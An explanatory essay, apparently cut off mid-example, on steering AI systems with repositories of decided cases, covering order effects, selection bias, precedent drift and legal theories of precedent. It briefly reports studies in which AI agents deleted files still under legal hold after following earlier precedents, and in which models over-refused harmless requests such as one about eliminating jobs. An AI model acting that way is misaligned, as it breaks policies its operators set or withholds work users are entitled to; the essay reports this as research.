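# Guiding AI behaviour by accumulated precedents: how order, selection and drift shape a repository of decided cases

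## What a precedent repository is, and how it can drift

A precedent repository is a collection of described situations, each with a decision, that people or AI systems use to guide decisions about new situations. Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States use such a collection. A judge with a new dispute looks up how earlier judges decided similar ones. Her ruling then joins the collection as a precedent, a decided case that guides or constrains later decisions. Some AI researchers propose to steer language models in the same way, using decided cases instead of fixed rules or alongside them.

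Unlike a fixed list of rules, a repository that takes in its own new decisions changes without anyone rewriting it. How it changes can depend on which cases arrived first and which ones somebody thought worth keeping.

### Why written principles leave cases open

Alignment here means getting AI models to follow people's requests, preferences and values. Developers often start from a constitution, a written set of general principles they use to train or guide a model. This approach has a problem familiar to lawyers, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes using the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Hart argued that any attempt to regulate the future is handicapped by "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Drafters do not know which situations will come up, so they have not worked out what they would want in them.

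Suppose a parent asks a chatbot for a homeschool science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change but still prepares the children for college, and the chatbot writes one that contains nothing false. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had language models judge whether this answer complies with OpenAI's published specification for its models, which calls for factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because it introduced no falsehoods. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed accuracy. Neither judge had overlooked anything; they disagreed because the principle does not specify whether an omission counts as inaccuracy.

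Across 5,000 such responses, each pair of the study's three judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues wrote their scenarios to force trade-offs between values, so the judges would presumably agree more often on everyday requests.

A recorded ruling on the homeschool request would settle that request and give the next judge a precedent to consult when, say, a parent wants a history course that skips a war.

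### The parts of a case and the cycle that uses it

A stored case has at least two parts. The facts describe the situation, and the label records the decision. In one case from *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a customer bought a co-operative survival game nine days ago, has played it for three hours, and wants a refund because an update removed the online co-op mode. Those are the facts, and the label is a single line, APPROVE or DENY. The policy behind the case, paraphrased from that of the online game store Steam, allows a refund for any reason within 14 days of purchase and under two hours of play, and leaves all other requests to discretionary review. It helps to keep facts and label separate, because a clerk can describe a request perfectly and still decide it wrongly.

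Labels can be more detailed than yes or no. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Washington, proposes a repository in which a complete entry states which kinds of AI response suit the case, such as a refusal, a general answer or a follow-up question.

Some repositories also store the reason for each decision. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) describes CASEY, a program that diagnosed heart failure and kept a causal explanation with each diagnosis. In law, the reason may matter more than the outcome. On one formal account of precedent, the reason model, a past decision binds later courts through how it ranks the reasons in the case.

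CASEY belongs to a branch of AI called case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing what is known about it. One of Aamodt and Plaza's illustrations is a financial consultant with a difficult loan application, who remembers a company in similar trouble and recommends refusal. They break the procedure into a cycle of four steps:

1. Retrieve the stored case or cases most similar to the new one.
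2. Reuse their solution, with changes where the situations differ.
3. Revise the result: test it in the world or put it before a teacher, and repair it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever seems likely to help with future problems.

Retention makes a solved case available for the next problem. It also involves choosing what to store. PROTOS, another early program, might not store a case that differed only slightly from an existing one, or might merge the two. Revision keeps errors out of this cycle. A system that skips it will store whatever solution reuse produced, right or wrong, and reuse that in turn.

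### When order begins to matter

A deliberately crude example is a refund desk that looks only at hours played. Its file holds two cases, an approval at 2 hours and a denial at 10, and it gives each new request the label of the nearest stored case. Two customers request refunds, one after 5 hours of play and one after 7.

| Order of arrival | Decisions without retention | Decisions with retention |
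|---|---|---|
| 5 hours, then 7 | 5: approve; 7: deny | 5: approve; 7: approve |
| 7 hours, then 5 | 7: deny; 5: approve | 7: deny; 5: deny |

With retention, the first customer's case becomes the second's nearest neighbour, so both customers get the same decision. If the first case were not retained, both customers would be compared with the same two stored cases, and it would make no difference who came first. Retention does not always make order matter. If the customers had 3 and 9 hours of play, each would get the same answer whichever came first, because each is so close to one of the original cases.

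One decision can affect the next even without a formal repository, because an AI agent working through a queue of tasks usually has its own earlier actions in view and can treat them as precedents. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents queues of ten items, such as old files to delete, and varied only the third. It was either an ordinary file or one whose legal hold had been lifted, so the agent could rightly delete it in both versions. The seventh item was a file still on hold. An agent that judged every file by its own status would wrongly delete the seventh equally often in both versions. All 13 models committed more violations after the lifted hold, by amounts that ranged from negligible to very large. Stopping the repository from retaining decisions therefore does not by itself make an agent's decisions independent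 of each other.

### How the cases reach a model

The most direct way for precedents to guide a model is through its context, the text it reads when it answers. Yao and colleagues study a design in which a lookup tool retrieves three similar past cases, which the model sees alongside the policy and the request. The policy nominally takes precedence over the cases, because the instructions tell the model to decide by applying the written criteria. A new case can influence decisions the same day it is added, and a deleted case no longer appears in searches. Because the model itself is unchanged, the same repository can also be used with a different model.

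Developers can instead use cases as training data. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compare written safety rules to statutes and illustrative cases to precedents. They imagine an instructor who wants students to attack a simple website she hosts herself. A model with a flat rule against producing cyberattacks would probably refuse to help, whereas a decided case can show why the controlled setting matters. In one set of tests, they put a short safety instruction and some cases in the prompt. In another, they had models reason through requests with that prompt, trained the models on the resulting reasoning and answers, and then removed the prompt. After this training, the cases influence the model through its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Deleting a bad case from the file does not remove its influence, and a new case has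 no effect until the next round of training. If the file drifts between rounds, the model picks up all the accumulated change at once.

The third use of a repository is as a test set. Developers run the model on the facts of each case and compare its answers with the labels. Jin and colleagues test theirs on StrongREJECT, which contains harmful requests that a model should refuse, and on safe requests from XSTest, which it should answer. A model that reacts to the word "eliminate", for example, may wrongly refuse a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company. The cases give the model no guidance, but they affect its behaviour indirectly, because developers rely partly on these scores to decide which model to release and what to fix in it. A wrong label can make good behaviour count as a fault, and an engineer may then train it away.

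### Order effects, selection effects and drift

An order effect is a difference in decisions or commitments caused only by the sequence in which a system decides the same cases. In the table above, for example, the same customers, starting file and method led to opposite results when the sequence changed.

A selection effect comes from which cases people bring, decide, keep or retrieve. Suppose the refund desk files its approvals and throws its denials away. It denies a refund to the first customer, who has played for 7 hours. It then approves one for a customer with 5 hours, and another for the next customer with 7. If the desk had kept every decision, it would have refused all three. Selection can also be well-intentioned. Feng and colleagues warn that ambiguous cases, and cases on which people take no firm stance, may make weak precedents. That seems right, but a repository without them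 will be least useful for the kind of request that led people to look for precedents in the first place.

Precedent drift is the gradual movement of a repository's decisions away from what its authorised deciders would endorse if they judged each case afresh. The refund desk can drift in three decisions. Its effective cut-off starts at 6 hours, halfway between the stored approval and the stored denial at 10. Customers with 5, 7 and 8 hours of play then arrive in that order. Each request is closer to an approval than to the denial, so the desk approves them all, and the cut-off rises to 7.5, then 8.5, then 9. Every decision follows the method. But if the store's manager would have denied the 8-hour request when shown it on its own, the file no longer represents her view.

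Order effects can occur without drift. The manager might regard the 5-hour and 7-hour requests as toss-ups and accept either pair of answers. Customers may still feel unfairly treated, but the repository stays within the range that its authority would endorse.

### Telling drift from legitimate development

A precedent system has to change to do its job, so change alone does not show that it has drifted. In Caputo's account of judging, the meaning of a rule becomes clearer as judges apply it to varied cases and resolve its ambiguities. For example, a refund policy that leaves hard requests to "review" provides no guidance on those requests until someone has reviewed some. Calling a change drift requires a baseline to measure it against and a view about who may set that baseline.

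One possible baseline for measuring drift is the set of labels in the original file. These are easy to check, but measured against them, every correction of an early mistake looks like decay. Another is the written policy, which works where it gives a definite answer. Tian and colleagues could rely on a similar baseline because the record for each file shows whether the hold is still active. But the policy gives no definite answer on the requests for which people most want precedents.

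The definition of drift used here takes fresh judgment by the authorised deciders as its baseline, so it allows for a change of mind. If the manager reconsiders and decides that 9 hours is a fair limit after all, a file that has moved to 9 has developed rather than drifted. A file that stayed at 6 would now be out of date, which is a separate problem with a similar result. The drawback of this baseline is that somebody has to judge again, without being swayed by the precedents under examination.

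Even within one study, the authority for the correct label can vary. For cases under real companies' policies, Yao and colleagues used the label given by the person who wrote the cases. For cases under invented policies, they accepted a label if the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached it in both of two attempts. They also asked three human annotators to agree on answers for a sample. The annotators agreed with the case author on all 20 stored cases in that sample, so the choice of human authority made no difference there. A model is a riskier baseline because, if it shares the leanings of the system that filled the repository, the two will agree and the check will find nothing wrong.

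The practical question rests on a political one, which Caputo puts as "whose values?" Feng and colleagues asked lawyers to name the considerations that matter in requests for legal advice, and asked members of the public to rate the answers. Lawyers and laypeople may well disagree about how much a chatbot should tell someone about their own lawsuit. If so, a repository whose cases slowly come to favour fuller answers would be drifting by one group's standard and improving by the other's, and no measurement will settle which group has the right to decide.

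Courts handle this partly through rules about who may change the law and how. Under the doctrine of stare decisis, lower courts follow the rulings of higher ones, and a court generally follows its own past decisions. This narrows the range of readings open to a judge. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) finds little like the doctrine in the methods developers use to train models on written principles. Stare decisis is not absolute. In a 2022 decision that Caputo cites, the US Supreme Court called adherence to precedent a norm "but not an inexorable command".

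Distinguishing means declining to follow a precedent because the new case differs from it in a relevant way. A refund desk that once refunded a game after 3 hours of play could refuse another customer who had also played for 3 hours, because the store had banned that customer for cheating. The earlier approval would still apply to everyone else.

A court overrules a precedent, removing its authority, when it judges the precedent wrong or outdated. Any court can distinguish a precedent, but only courts of sufficient rank can overrule one. The equivalent in a repository is relabelling or removing a case, and the maintainer has to decide which people or programs may do that.

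## Proposals for building repositories, and the first tests of them

Feng and colleagues propose filling a repository in four steps: collect questions that people might put to an AI system, ask experts what matters in them, have a language model write variations, and have members of the public judge possible answers. They tried the method on requests for legal advice, with money from an OpenAI grant programme for democratic input to AI.

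### From a forum question to a stored case

The team started with 33 "seed" cases. Some came from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people describe their legal troubles, and the team lightly edited a few of these for clarity and anonymity. Others came from case studies and court cases that the team's practising attorney knew, according to the project's University of Washington website.

In one seed, the owner of a mobile-game company with millions of users across the United States asks what the company's legal strategy should include. The games are free, and the company makes money from small in-game purchases, advertising, and selling user data. Its terms of service disclose the data sales.

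In August 2023 the team showed its seeds to 20 legal experts, most of them practising lawyers in the United States or Britain, in six online workshops of three or four people. Each seed came with five reply templates, which the team had derived from how OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to answer.

| Template | What the game company's owner would read |
|---|---|
| Content violation | A warning that the question may break the content policy |
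| Refusal | Advice to consult a professional |
| High-level answer without facts | General advice, such as writing clear terms of service and a privacy policy |
| Specific answer with facts | The names of laws that may apply, such as the federal law on children's online privacy |
| Follow-up question | A question about whether the game is mainly for children or has an age limit |

The team asked each expert to call a template appropriate if she had no concerns about the user reading that kind of answer. She then explained which features of the case led to her choice. The team called these features key dimensions and collected 28 of them across the workshops, according to a project poster by Feng and colleagues. For the game company, the dimensions included where it operates, whether its ad providers also collect data, whether minors play, what kind of data it gathers, and how it words its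 terms of service.

A dimension marks something as relevant without settling how it should affect the response. For example, if children play the games, one lawyer may want the chatbot to refuse, and another may want it to name the children's privacy law straight away.

The third step creates more cases by varying the seeds. The team gave GPT-4 a seed, one dimension, the number of variations to write, and some of the experts' remarks, from which the model could infer possible values for the dimension. When asked for three variations on the ad providers, GPT-4 wrote one in which they collect no data, one in which they collect data but keep it to themselves, and one in which they share it with the company. If people approve of a specific answer to the first two owners but not to the third, data sharing probably explains the difference.

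That inference needs care because GPT-4 changed the owner's question as well as the ad providers. In the seed, the owner asks an open question about legal strategy, while in all three variations the owner asks specifically about privacy law, advertising rules and user consent. A rater might prefer a specific answer to a variation simply because the question is more specific. Comparing the three variations with each other is therefore safer than comparing any of them with the seed.

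In the last step, crowd workers read a case with five responses, one for each template. They rate each response from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. In a separate task, workers repair generated cases, for example by deleting nonsensical details, and the repaired cases go back for rating. The team planned to repeat this until it had enough ratings and repairs, but was still looking for a way to tell when it had enough.

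The mobile-game case never got a label. Feng and colleagues report no ratings for it, and the project's website describes the public rating as a pilot study whose results are not yet out. They also leave open how to turn ratings into a decision when people disagree, for example when half the raters consider the specific answer helpful and half consider it dangerous. The University of Washington site suggests that the losing side may still accept the outcome if the process was democratic and took its opinions into account. That may be right, but it concerns the legitimacy of the decision, and somebody still has to choose the label.

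### What the recipe selects before anyone uses it

All of this takes place before the repository has guided a single answer, and each step has already favoured some cases over others.

The seeds over-represent people who post legal questions on Reddit and situations that one attorney happened to remember. The team also looked for questions where several values might conflict, so its seeds will contain more such conflicts than a chatbot's ordinary traffic. This is a sensible use of experts' time, but the proportion of refusals in such a repository doesn't show how often a model should refuse in general.

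The templates restrict the possible labels. The team based the templates on what GPT models already did, so the public cannot approve a kind of answer that those models did not give in 2023, however good it might be. The workshops narrow the range of answers further. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that case law is mainly a Western practice and want future workshops to include experts from other legal traditions.

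The dimensions determine which variations exist. None of the team's five dimensions for the game company concerns in-game purchases. Someone working from that list would ask GPT-4 to vary the ad providers and the players' ages, but not, say, whether players pay for a random prize. If that difference matters to the public, no pair of cases in the repository will reveal it. Caputo objects more generally that the method explores only what some group already considers important.

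Caputo's remedy is to leave the experts out of this step. Members of the public would choose principles, and a language model would generate many situations in which those principles apply, so that a sense of which similarities matter emerges from people's decisions. This removes one bias but may add another, because the model determines which situations people see. Caputo describes such models as majoritarian, meaning that they reproduce the most common view in their training data. They may therefore keep producing familiar controversies and miss unusual ones.

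Feng and colleagues also warn about cases on which people take no firm stance, for example because they do not much care about the outcome. A careless maintainer could easily confuse this indifference with disagreement, since a response that every rater scores 3 has the same average as one that half of them score 1 and the other half 5. Maintainers who filter on the average will therefore discard cases of strong disagreement along with cases of indifference. The team mentions existing tools that could help, including one that records how uncertain each rater is, but does not commit to a rule.

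### Letting past decisions settle new ones

Two members of the same team, Chen and Zhang (2025), did measure what a repository of decided cases can achieve. In *Case Law Grounding*, they compared judges given past cases with judges given written rules. They first circulated the work in 2023, and the language model they tested, GPT-4 Turbo preview, is now several generations old.

In the first of two tasks, judges decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities: r/Games, r/Coronavirus, and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers who was in the wrong in a personal conflict. The right answer was what the community's moderators had done. In the second task, judges rated how toxic a social media post was on a scale from 1 to 5. The right answer was the average rating from one of two groups of people, rounded to a whole number. One group had seen toxic posts but never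 been the target of any, and the other had both seen them and been a target.

With past cases, a decision took three steps:

1. A program retrieved the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new one. It measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together.
2. The judge marked each of the 15 as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. The most common decision among the chosen precedents became the decision on the new case. In a tie, the precedent closest to the new case settled it.

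Suppose the new comment invites people to join a chat server for a game. The judge picks four earlier comments as precedents. Moderators removed three of them and kept one, so the new comment is removed, even if the judge would have kept it. Chen and Zhang call precedents used this way "binding".

When the judge finds no precedent among the 15 retrieved cases, their rule treats all of them as tied, so the closest one determines the outcome even though the judge has just marked it as not applicable. A court that distinguished every earlier case could decide on other grounds.

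Chen and Zhang recruited 35 people from the Reddit communities and 60 crowd workers as the human judges. The judges without cases used the community's published guidelines or, for toxicity, a list of rules adapted from the original raters' instructions. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the judges with cases were.

| Group whose judgments set the standard | Gain for people | Gain for GPT-4 Turbo preview |
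|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These gains are large, and it is encouraging that they appear in two quite different tasks, but some of them rest on very few cases. People judged only ten comments from r/Coronavirus and twenty from r/Games, with about three judges for each comment, so a few different answers could have changed those two figures noticeably.

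Chen and Zhang suspect that r/AmItheAsshole showed no gain because the community is tolerant. Its moderators tended to be lenient even in doubtful cases, such as stories that readers thought were invented. Precedents help most with ambiguous concepts, so they may have less to clarify in a community that mostly lets ambiguous comments stand. Chen and Zhang did not test this hypothesis.

### Where the gain came from

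After reading the cases, the human judges also gave their own final decision, and they could ignore the precedents they had just chosen. In the four groups where binding precedents beat the rules, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions under the rules, so the advantage seems to have come from counting the earlier decisions. People could pick out relevant cases fairly well, but reading those cases did not reliably make their own decisions match the community's.

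In r/AmItheAsshole the pattern was reversed. Deciding freely after reading the cases beat the rules by 20 percentage points, a significant gain, while binding precedents gave no significant gain. With five groups, it is hard to say whether this is a real difference between communities or partly luck.

Chen and Zhang could not run the same comparison for the language model, GPT-4 Turbo preview, because its context window could not hold all the precedents at once. They instead asked it about each retrieved case in a separate prompt. Longer context windows soon removed this limit. Caputo mentions a version of Google's Gemini, announced in February 2024, that could take in a million tokens, or more than 700,000 words.

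Newer designs, such as the refund desk that Yao and colleagues studied, show the model several cases at once and let it decide for itself. When people in Chen and Zhang's experiment were similarly free to decide, four of the five groups gained little. Today's models may well use cases better than those people did, but the figures for GPT-4 Turbo preview are not evidence of this, because they come from a system in which the model only chose precedents and a vote determined the decision.

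The number of retrieved cases mattered too. Chen and Zhang estimated the effect of retrieving fewer by dropping the judges' selections from the more distant cases. Accuracy levelled off at about three retrieved cases for one of the toxicity groups and at about five for r/Coronavirus, but was still improving at ten for r/Games. With only one or three cases, results were erratic, and the retrieved set sometimes contained no case with the right decision, so even a perfect judge would have failed.

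The refund desk in the previous section copied the single nearest case, so its decisions depended about as much as possible on which cases happened to be on file. If it took a vote among the fifteen nearest cases instead, one odd decision would usually lose. The vote would give less protection against an odd decision that later cases had already copied, because the copies would be counted too.

### What the experiment could not show about order

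Chen and Zhang shuffled each set of decisions at random, used a tenth of it as precedents and drew test cases from another tenth. They kept the file of precedents fixed, adding no decisions that participants or models made during the experiment, so no order effect like the one in the refund example could arise.

The random split also ignored dates, so some of the "past" decisions may have come after the comments they helped to judge. This does not matter for testing whether a community's decisions predict one another better than its written rules do, and in four cases out of five they did. But the experiment did not test a repository as it would be used, with only earlier decisions available and standards that may have changed since. Chen and Zhang point out that a community's norms shift as its membership changes. They checked that the written guidelines had stayed much the same over the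 period, but moderators can become stricter without any change to the guidelines.

Every precedent in the moderation task was a real moderator's decision. If a repository also retained a model's decisions, a growing share of its cases would be ones no moderator had looked at, and the measured gains might not hold.

The experiment did leave room for selection effects within a single decision. Chen and Zhang define a precedent as a past case similar enough to support a similar decision, and add that it falls on the same side of the line as the new case. A judge can hardly apply this definition without already having a view on the new case. The prompt for GPT-4 Turbo preview also gave the moderator's decision on the old comment before asking whether that comment was relevant. A judge inclined to keep the new comment could therefore honestly find the kept comments more relevant than the removed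 ones.

Chen and Zhang see an advantage in having judges record which cases they select. Two judges who disagree can compare their selections and find where they diverged. An auditor could use the same record to look for one-sided selection, which would be much harder to detect if a judge only announced a result.

### What cases add to a constitution

Chen and Zhang's results suggest that cases can help, but don't explain why a past decision should guide a new one. Caputo looks for an explanation in the work of two legal philosophers, Ronald Dworkin and Cass Sunstein.

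Dworkin's ideal judge starts with several possible readings of the law. She discards those that do not fit most of the important precedents, or that express no principle of justice. From the rest, she chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo compares this last step to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on another model's feedback, which is based on written principles. He thinks the method should borrow from Dworkin a ranking of principles, to settle conflicts between them, and a stock of approved applications that new readings have to fit.

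Sunstein distrusts grand principles and starts from cases. In his account, lawyers compare a new dispute with earlier ones and form modest principles that explain the comparison. People who disagree about morality can often agree on an outcome, which he calls an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, two raters might both want a chatbot to be more careful with the game company if children play its games. One may think that parents should control their children's data, and the other that companies should not profit from children at all. The repository can record the answer they share without settling that disagreement.

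According to Caputo, cases mainly add predictability to a constitution. If a constitution only tells a model to be fair, the model relies on what "fair" roughly meant in its training data, and the developers may not learn what that was until after they release the model. A set of decisions that people have judged fair gives the word a meaning the developers have already seen. Caputo admits that the model still needs some prior understanding of fairness to learn from such cases, much as a lawyer knows what the words of a statute mean before she looks up how courts have applied them.

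Caputo recounts an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model a single instruction, roughly to do what is good for humanity. The model detected harmful behaviour better than one trained on human feedback, but more detailed constitutions were still better for steering particular kinds of behaviour. This suggests that cases will be more useful in specific disputes, such as how much to tell the owner of the game company, than for stopping a model from doing obvious harm.

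His preferred scheme combines the two. People would choose or write principles, a model would generate situations that test them, and people would decide those situations and explain why. Situations that involve several principles would go to people who had chosen different ones. If they still agreed on an answer, the system would store it as a "fixed point" for later reasoning. Caputo suggests adapting the platform on which Anthropic had already let members of the public vote on constitutional principles. He presents the scheme as something to test and reports no results of his own.

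### The problem of relevant likeness

Drawing on Sunstein, Caputo acknowledges a weakness. Any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others, and one cannot tell from the cases alone which similarities matter. Hart gives the example of a father who takes off his hat on entering a church to show his son how to behave. The boy sees what his father does but cannot tell which parts to copy.

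A crossword app for adults that shows adverts and sells data about its users would make money in a similar way to the game company but have different users. It should inherit the game company's cautious stored answer if the reason for caution was the sale of data, but not if the reason was that children might be playing. A label alone does not show which reason applied.

The University of Washington method tries to solve this with families of cases that differ in one dimension. If people's answers change when the players become adults, a model can learn that age was the reason. But the maintainers have to guess the right dimension first, and varying only one thing is not easy, as the rewritten owners' questions show. Adding many more examples would help, but Caputo considers it impracticable to cover nearly every possibility this way, and doing so would defeat the purpose of precedents, which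 is to avoid deciding everything in advance.

He therefore asks for oversight of how models draw their analogies, ideally by public deliberation. He compares this to the US Congress, which can pass a law to overturn a court's reading of a statute and so tell the courts that they extended it in the wrong direction. Similarly, the manager of a refund desk could leave every stored case unchanged but announce that hours of play should now count for less than whether the game still works.

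### What happens after the first cases are in

The three proposals go into much more detail about filling a repository than about running one.

| Proposal | Retention | Sequence | Choice of cases | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | As future work, add new queries that have no close precedent | No provision | Seeds, expert dimensions, generated variations; weak precedents discouraged | Workers repair generated cases; experts and the public keep contributing; no procedure for changing a label |
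| Chen and Zhang | None in the experiments | No provision | A random sample of past decisions, then the 15 closest, then the judge's selection | None; the method treats past decisions as reliable |
| Caputo | The public's decisions and reasons return to the system as fixed points | Earlier decisions influence which situations the model generates next | Situations generated from principles that the public chooses | Public oversight of how models draw analogies |

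Feng and colleagues' retention rule would keep the repository from filling up with near-duplicates, but it also makes the order of arrival matter. Suppose the makers of two similar games ask for advice, one whose players are mostly 12 and one whose players are mostly 16, and neither request has a close precedent yet. The first request becomes a stored case and goes to the public for judgment. The second then has a close precedent and need not be stored. The order of the requests therefore determines which game the public judges, and that judgment then guides advice about both.

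The effect should be milder than at the refund desk, because people judge each stored case themselves rather than copying its neighbour's label. But they never see the second request, so whether it gets the answer they would have given depends on how well the system detects that a four-year age difference might matter.

In Caputo's scheme, order matters because once people have agreed on a fixed point, the model can present them with similar situations. If the first agreement concerns children's privacy, the next round may explore that subject in more detail, while a group that began with advertising would build up a different collection. Caputo treats this feedback as a way of directing people's attention, and his discussion of case-based alignment does not consider whether two groups with the same values could reach different results. By contrast, Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty propose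 a formal theory for machines in which every new decision must meet a condition before it is added to the repository.

The larger gap is in how to correct past decisions. Feng and colleagues want experts and the public to keep updating the repository, and their repair task lets people fix a badly written case before they judge it, but they do not explain how to reverse a judgment that later looks wrong. Chen and Zhang's vote gives a moderator's mistake the same weight as a sound decision. The history of Caputo's term "fixed point" counts against expecting reversals to be rare, though the term itself might suggest that they will be. In 1993 Sunstein gave *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court's decision on abortion, as an example of a fixed point, and Caputo notes that it turned out not to be one.

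### Examples in developers' own documents

Developers already use something similar but simpler, which is to put examples in written guidelines. Chen and Zhang distinguish these examples from retrieved precedents. Guideline writers choose the examples when they write the guideline, so every later judge sees the same ones, whatever case they are deciding.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the specification in the homeschool example, uses examples in this way. Its 2025 versions illustrate many principles with a sample request and two replies, one that OpenAI prefers and one that it rejects. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 relies more on explanation, but it also works through some situations. One of these is close to a decided case with its reason attached. An airline instructs its chatbot not to discuss the weather, and Anthropic reasons that a new employee would assume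 a sensible purpose, such as not appearing to give authoritative advice about delays, and wants Claude to assume the same.

Both companies change their examples by revising the document. A model's answers to customers do not automatically become official examples, so these collections cannot drift through retention as the refund desk did. However, a new kind of request has no example until someone at the company writes one. Selection effects remain, since company staff decide which situations deserve an example, and a vivid example may influence the model well beyond the situation it was written for.

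Researchers have also begun training language models on cases. When Caputo wrote, the University of Washington team intended to train a model on its cases but had not yet done so. He has since begun working with the team. Jin and colleagues, a separate group, published results from such training in January 2026. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. The trained models were less likely to comply with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. Developers who rely only on detailed rules often have to accept more of one of these errors to reduce the other.

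## The logic of precedent: when the order of decisions changes the outcome

Canavotto and Horty require a new decision to be consistent with those already in the repository before it is added. Checking this depends on an account of what a past decision commits later deciders to. John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, gives one in his reason model. Under this model, a decision binds later deciders by ranking the reasons in the case. The model is precise enough that we can prove when the order of cases matters.

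### A household with two authorities

In *The Logic of Precedent*, Horty (2025) starts with two parents, Jo and Jack, who agree to treat each other's decisions about their children as precedents. Emma, who is nine, asks Jo if she can stay up and watch TV. She has done her chores and homework but has not finished her dinner. Jo lets her because she is nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks Jack the same thing. He has also done his chores and not finished his dinner, but Jack refuses because Max has not done his homework.

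Max can object that the night before, Jo created the rule that children aged nine or over may stay up. The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin would side with Max, because they hold that a rule from an earlier case controls every later case it fits unless a court with the necessary authority overrules it. Most legal theorists, however, would allow Jack to distinguish the two cases by changing the rule to "Children aged nine or over may stay up, unless they have not done their homework", which leaves the decision about Emma unchanged. Horty calls this view the standard model.

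If Jack can rewrite Jo's rule, it is not obvious how the rule constrains him. Joseph Raz, drawing on earlier work by A.W.B. Simpson, answered that a later court may change a rule only if the change meets two conditions:

1. It narrows the rule by adding a restriction.
2. The narrowed rule still supports the outcome of the case that introduced it, and of any later case that relied on it.

Jack's new rule meets both conditions. "Girls may stay up" would break the first, because it covers a seven-year-old girl and Jo's rule did not. "Children aged nine or over who have finished their dinner may stay up" would break the second, because Emma had not finished hers.

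In this example, the power to distinguish removes an order effect that strict rules would create. Suppose Max had asked first. Jack would have refused because Max hadn't finished his homework, and Jo could still have let Emma stay up the next day because she had done hers. So on Alexander and Sherwin's view, Max watches TV if Emma asks before him and goes to bed if she asks after him. On the standard model, he goes to bed either way.

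### From rules to ranked reasons

In the reason model, rules no longer bind. The model starts from factors, which are features of a case that favour one outcome. In Jo and Jack's household, being at least nine and having done the chores favour staying up, and an unfinished dinner and unfinished homework count against it. A reason is a set of one or more factors that favour the same side.

A decided case has three parts:

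- The facts are all the factors present, on both sides.
- The rule links a reason found among those facts to the outcome it supports, such as "at least nine, so stay up".
- The outcome is the decision itself, which a repository stores as the label.

Whoever decides a case ranks her reason above every opposing reason that was present. Jo ranked being at least nine above an unfinished dinner. Jack ranked unfinished homework above being at least nine, above finished chores, and above both together. Adding factors on the winning side does not weaken a reason, so Jo's decision also implies a ranking of being at least nine with finished chores above an unfinished dinner.

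A collection of cases is inconsistent if it ranks one reason both above and below another. If the collection is consistent, a decider may choose any outcome and reason that keep it that way. If no available reason for one outcome would keep the collection consistent, she must choose the other.

Two decisions with opposite outcomes clash exactly when the reason for each is present in the facts of the other. Both deciders then weighed the same two reasons and ranked them in opposite ways. If either reason is missing from the other case, one decider never weighed it, so the decisions don't clash. Two decisions with the same outcome never clash.

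Jo's and Jack's decisions pass the test. Max is over nine, so his case contains Jo's reason, but Emma had done her homework, so her case does not contain Jack's reason. If Jack had refused because of the unfinished dinner, the two decisions would have conflicted.

Suppose Emma leaves her dinner again, this time without having done her chores. Jack must let her stay up, because the only factor against it is the dinner, and Jo ranked Emma's age above that without mentioning chores. Under a more cautious theory, which Horty calls the a fortiori model, the stated reason doesn't matter. A precedent binds a later decider only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side as the old one. On that theory Jack could refuse, because Emma's case was stronger when she had done her chores.

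If a seven-year-old cousin has done his chores but not finished his dinner, neither model settles what Jack should do, because nobody has yet ranked chores against dinner.

Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) shows that the reason model and the standard model are equivalent, even though the first is based on ranking reasons and the second on rewriting rules. Suppose an old rule fits a new case, but the new decider wants the opposite outcome. She adds an exception to the rule, consisting of "unless" followed by her own reason. This always narrows the rule, so it meets the first Raz/Simpson condition. It breaks the second exactly when her reason was already present in the old case, because the exception would then apply there too and the rule would no longer support the old outcome. That is also exactly when the two decisions rank the reasons in opposite orders, because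 both reasons are then present in both cases.

### The same deciders in a different order

Jo's and Jack's decisions fit together in either order, but order matters in the following invented example. Two reviewers decide whether a chatbot should explain how to open a particular padlock without its key. Two factors favour helping the user: the method is already widely published (p1), and she says she owns the lock (p2). The fact that a burglar could use the answer (d1) favours refusing.

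Reviewer A gets a request with p1 and d1. Using his own judgment, he would help because of p1. Reviewer B gets a request with p1, p2 and d1. Using her own judgment, she would refuse because of d1.

| Order | A's request (p1, d1) | B's request (p1, p2, d1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither follows precedent | Help | Refuse |
| A decides first | Help, because of p1 | Must help |
| B decides first | Must refuse | Refuse, because of d1 |

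If A decides first, he ranks p1 above d1. B's case also contains p1, and her only reason to refuse is d1, so refusing would conflict with A's decision. If B decides first, she ranks d1 above p1, p2 and the two together. A's only reason to help is p1, which B has already ranked below d1, so helping would conflict with her decision.

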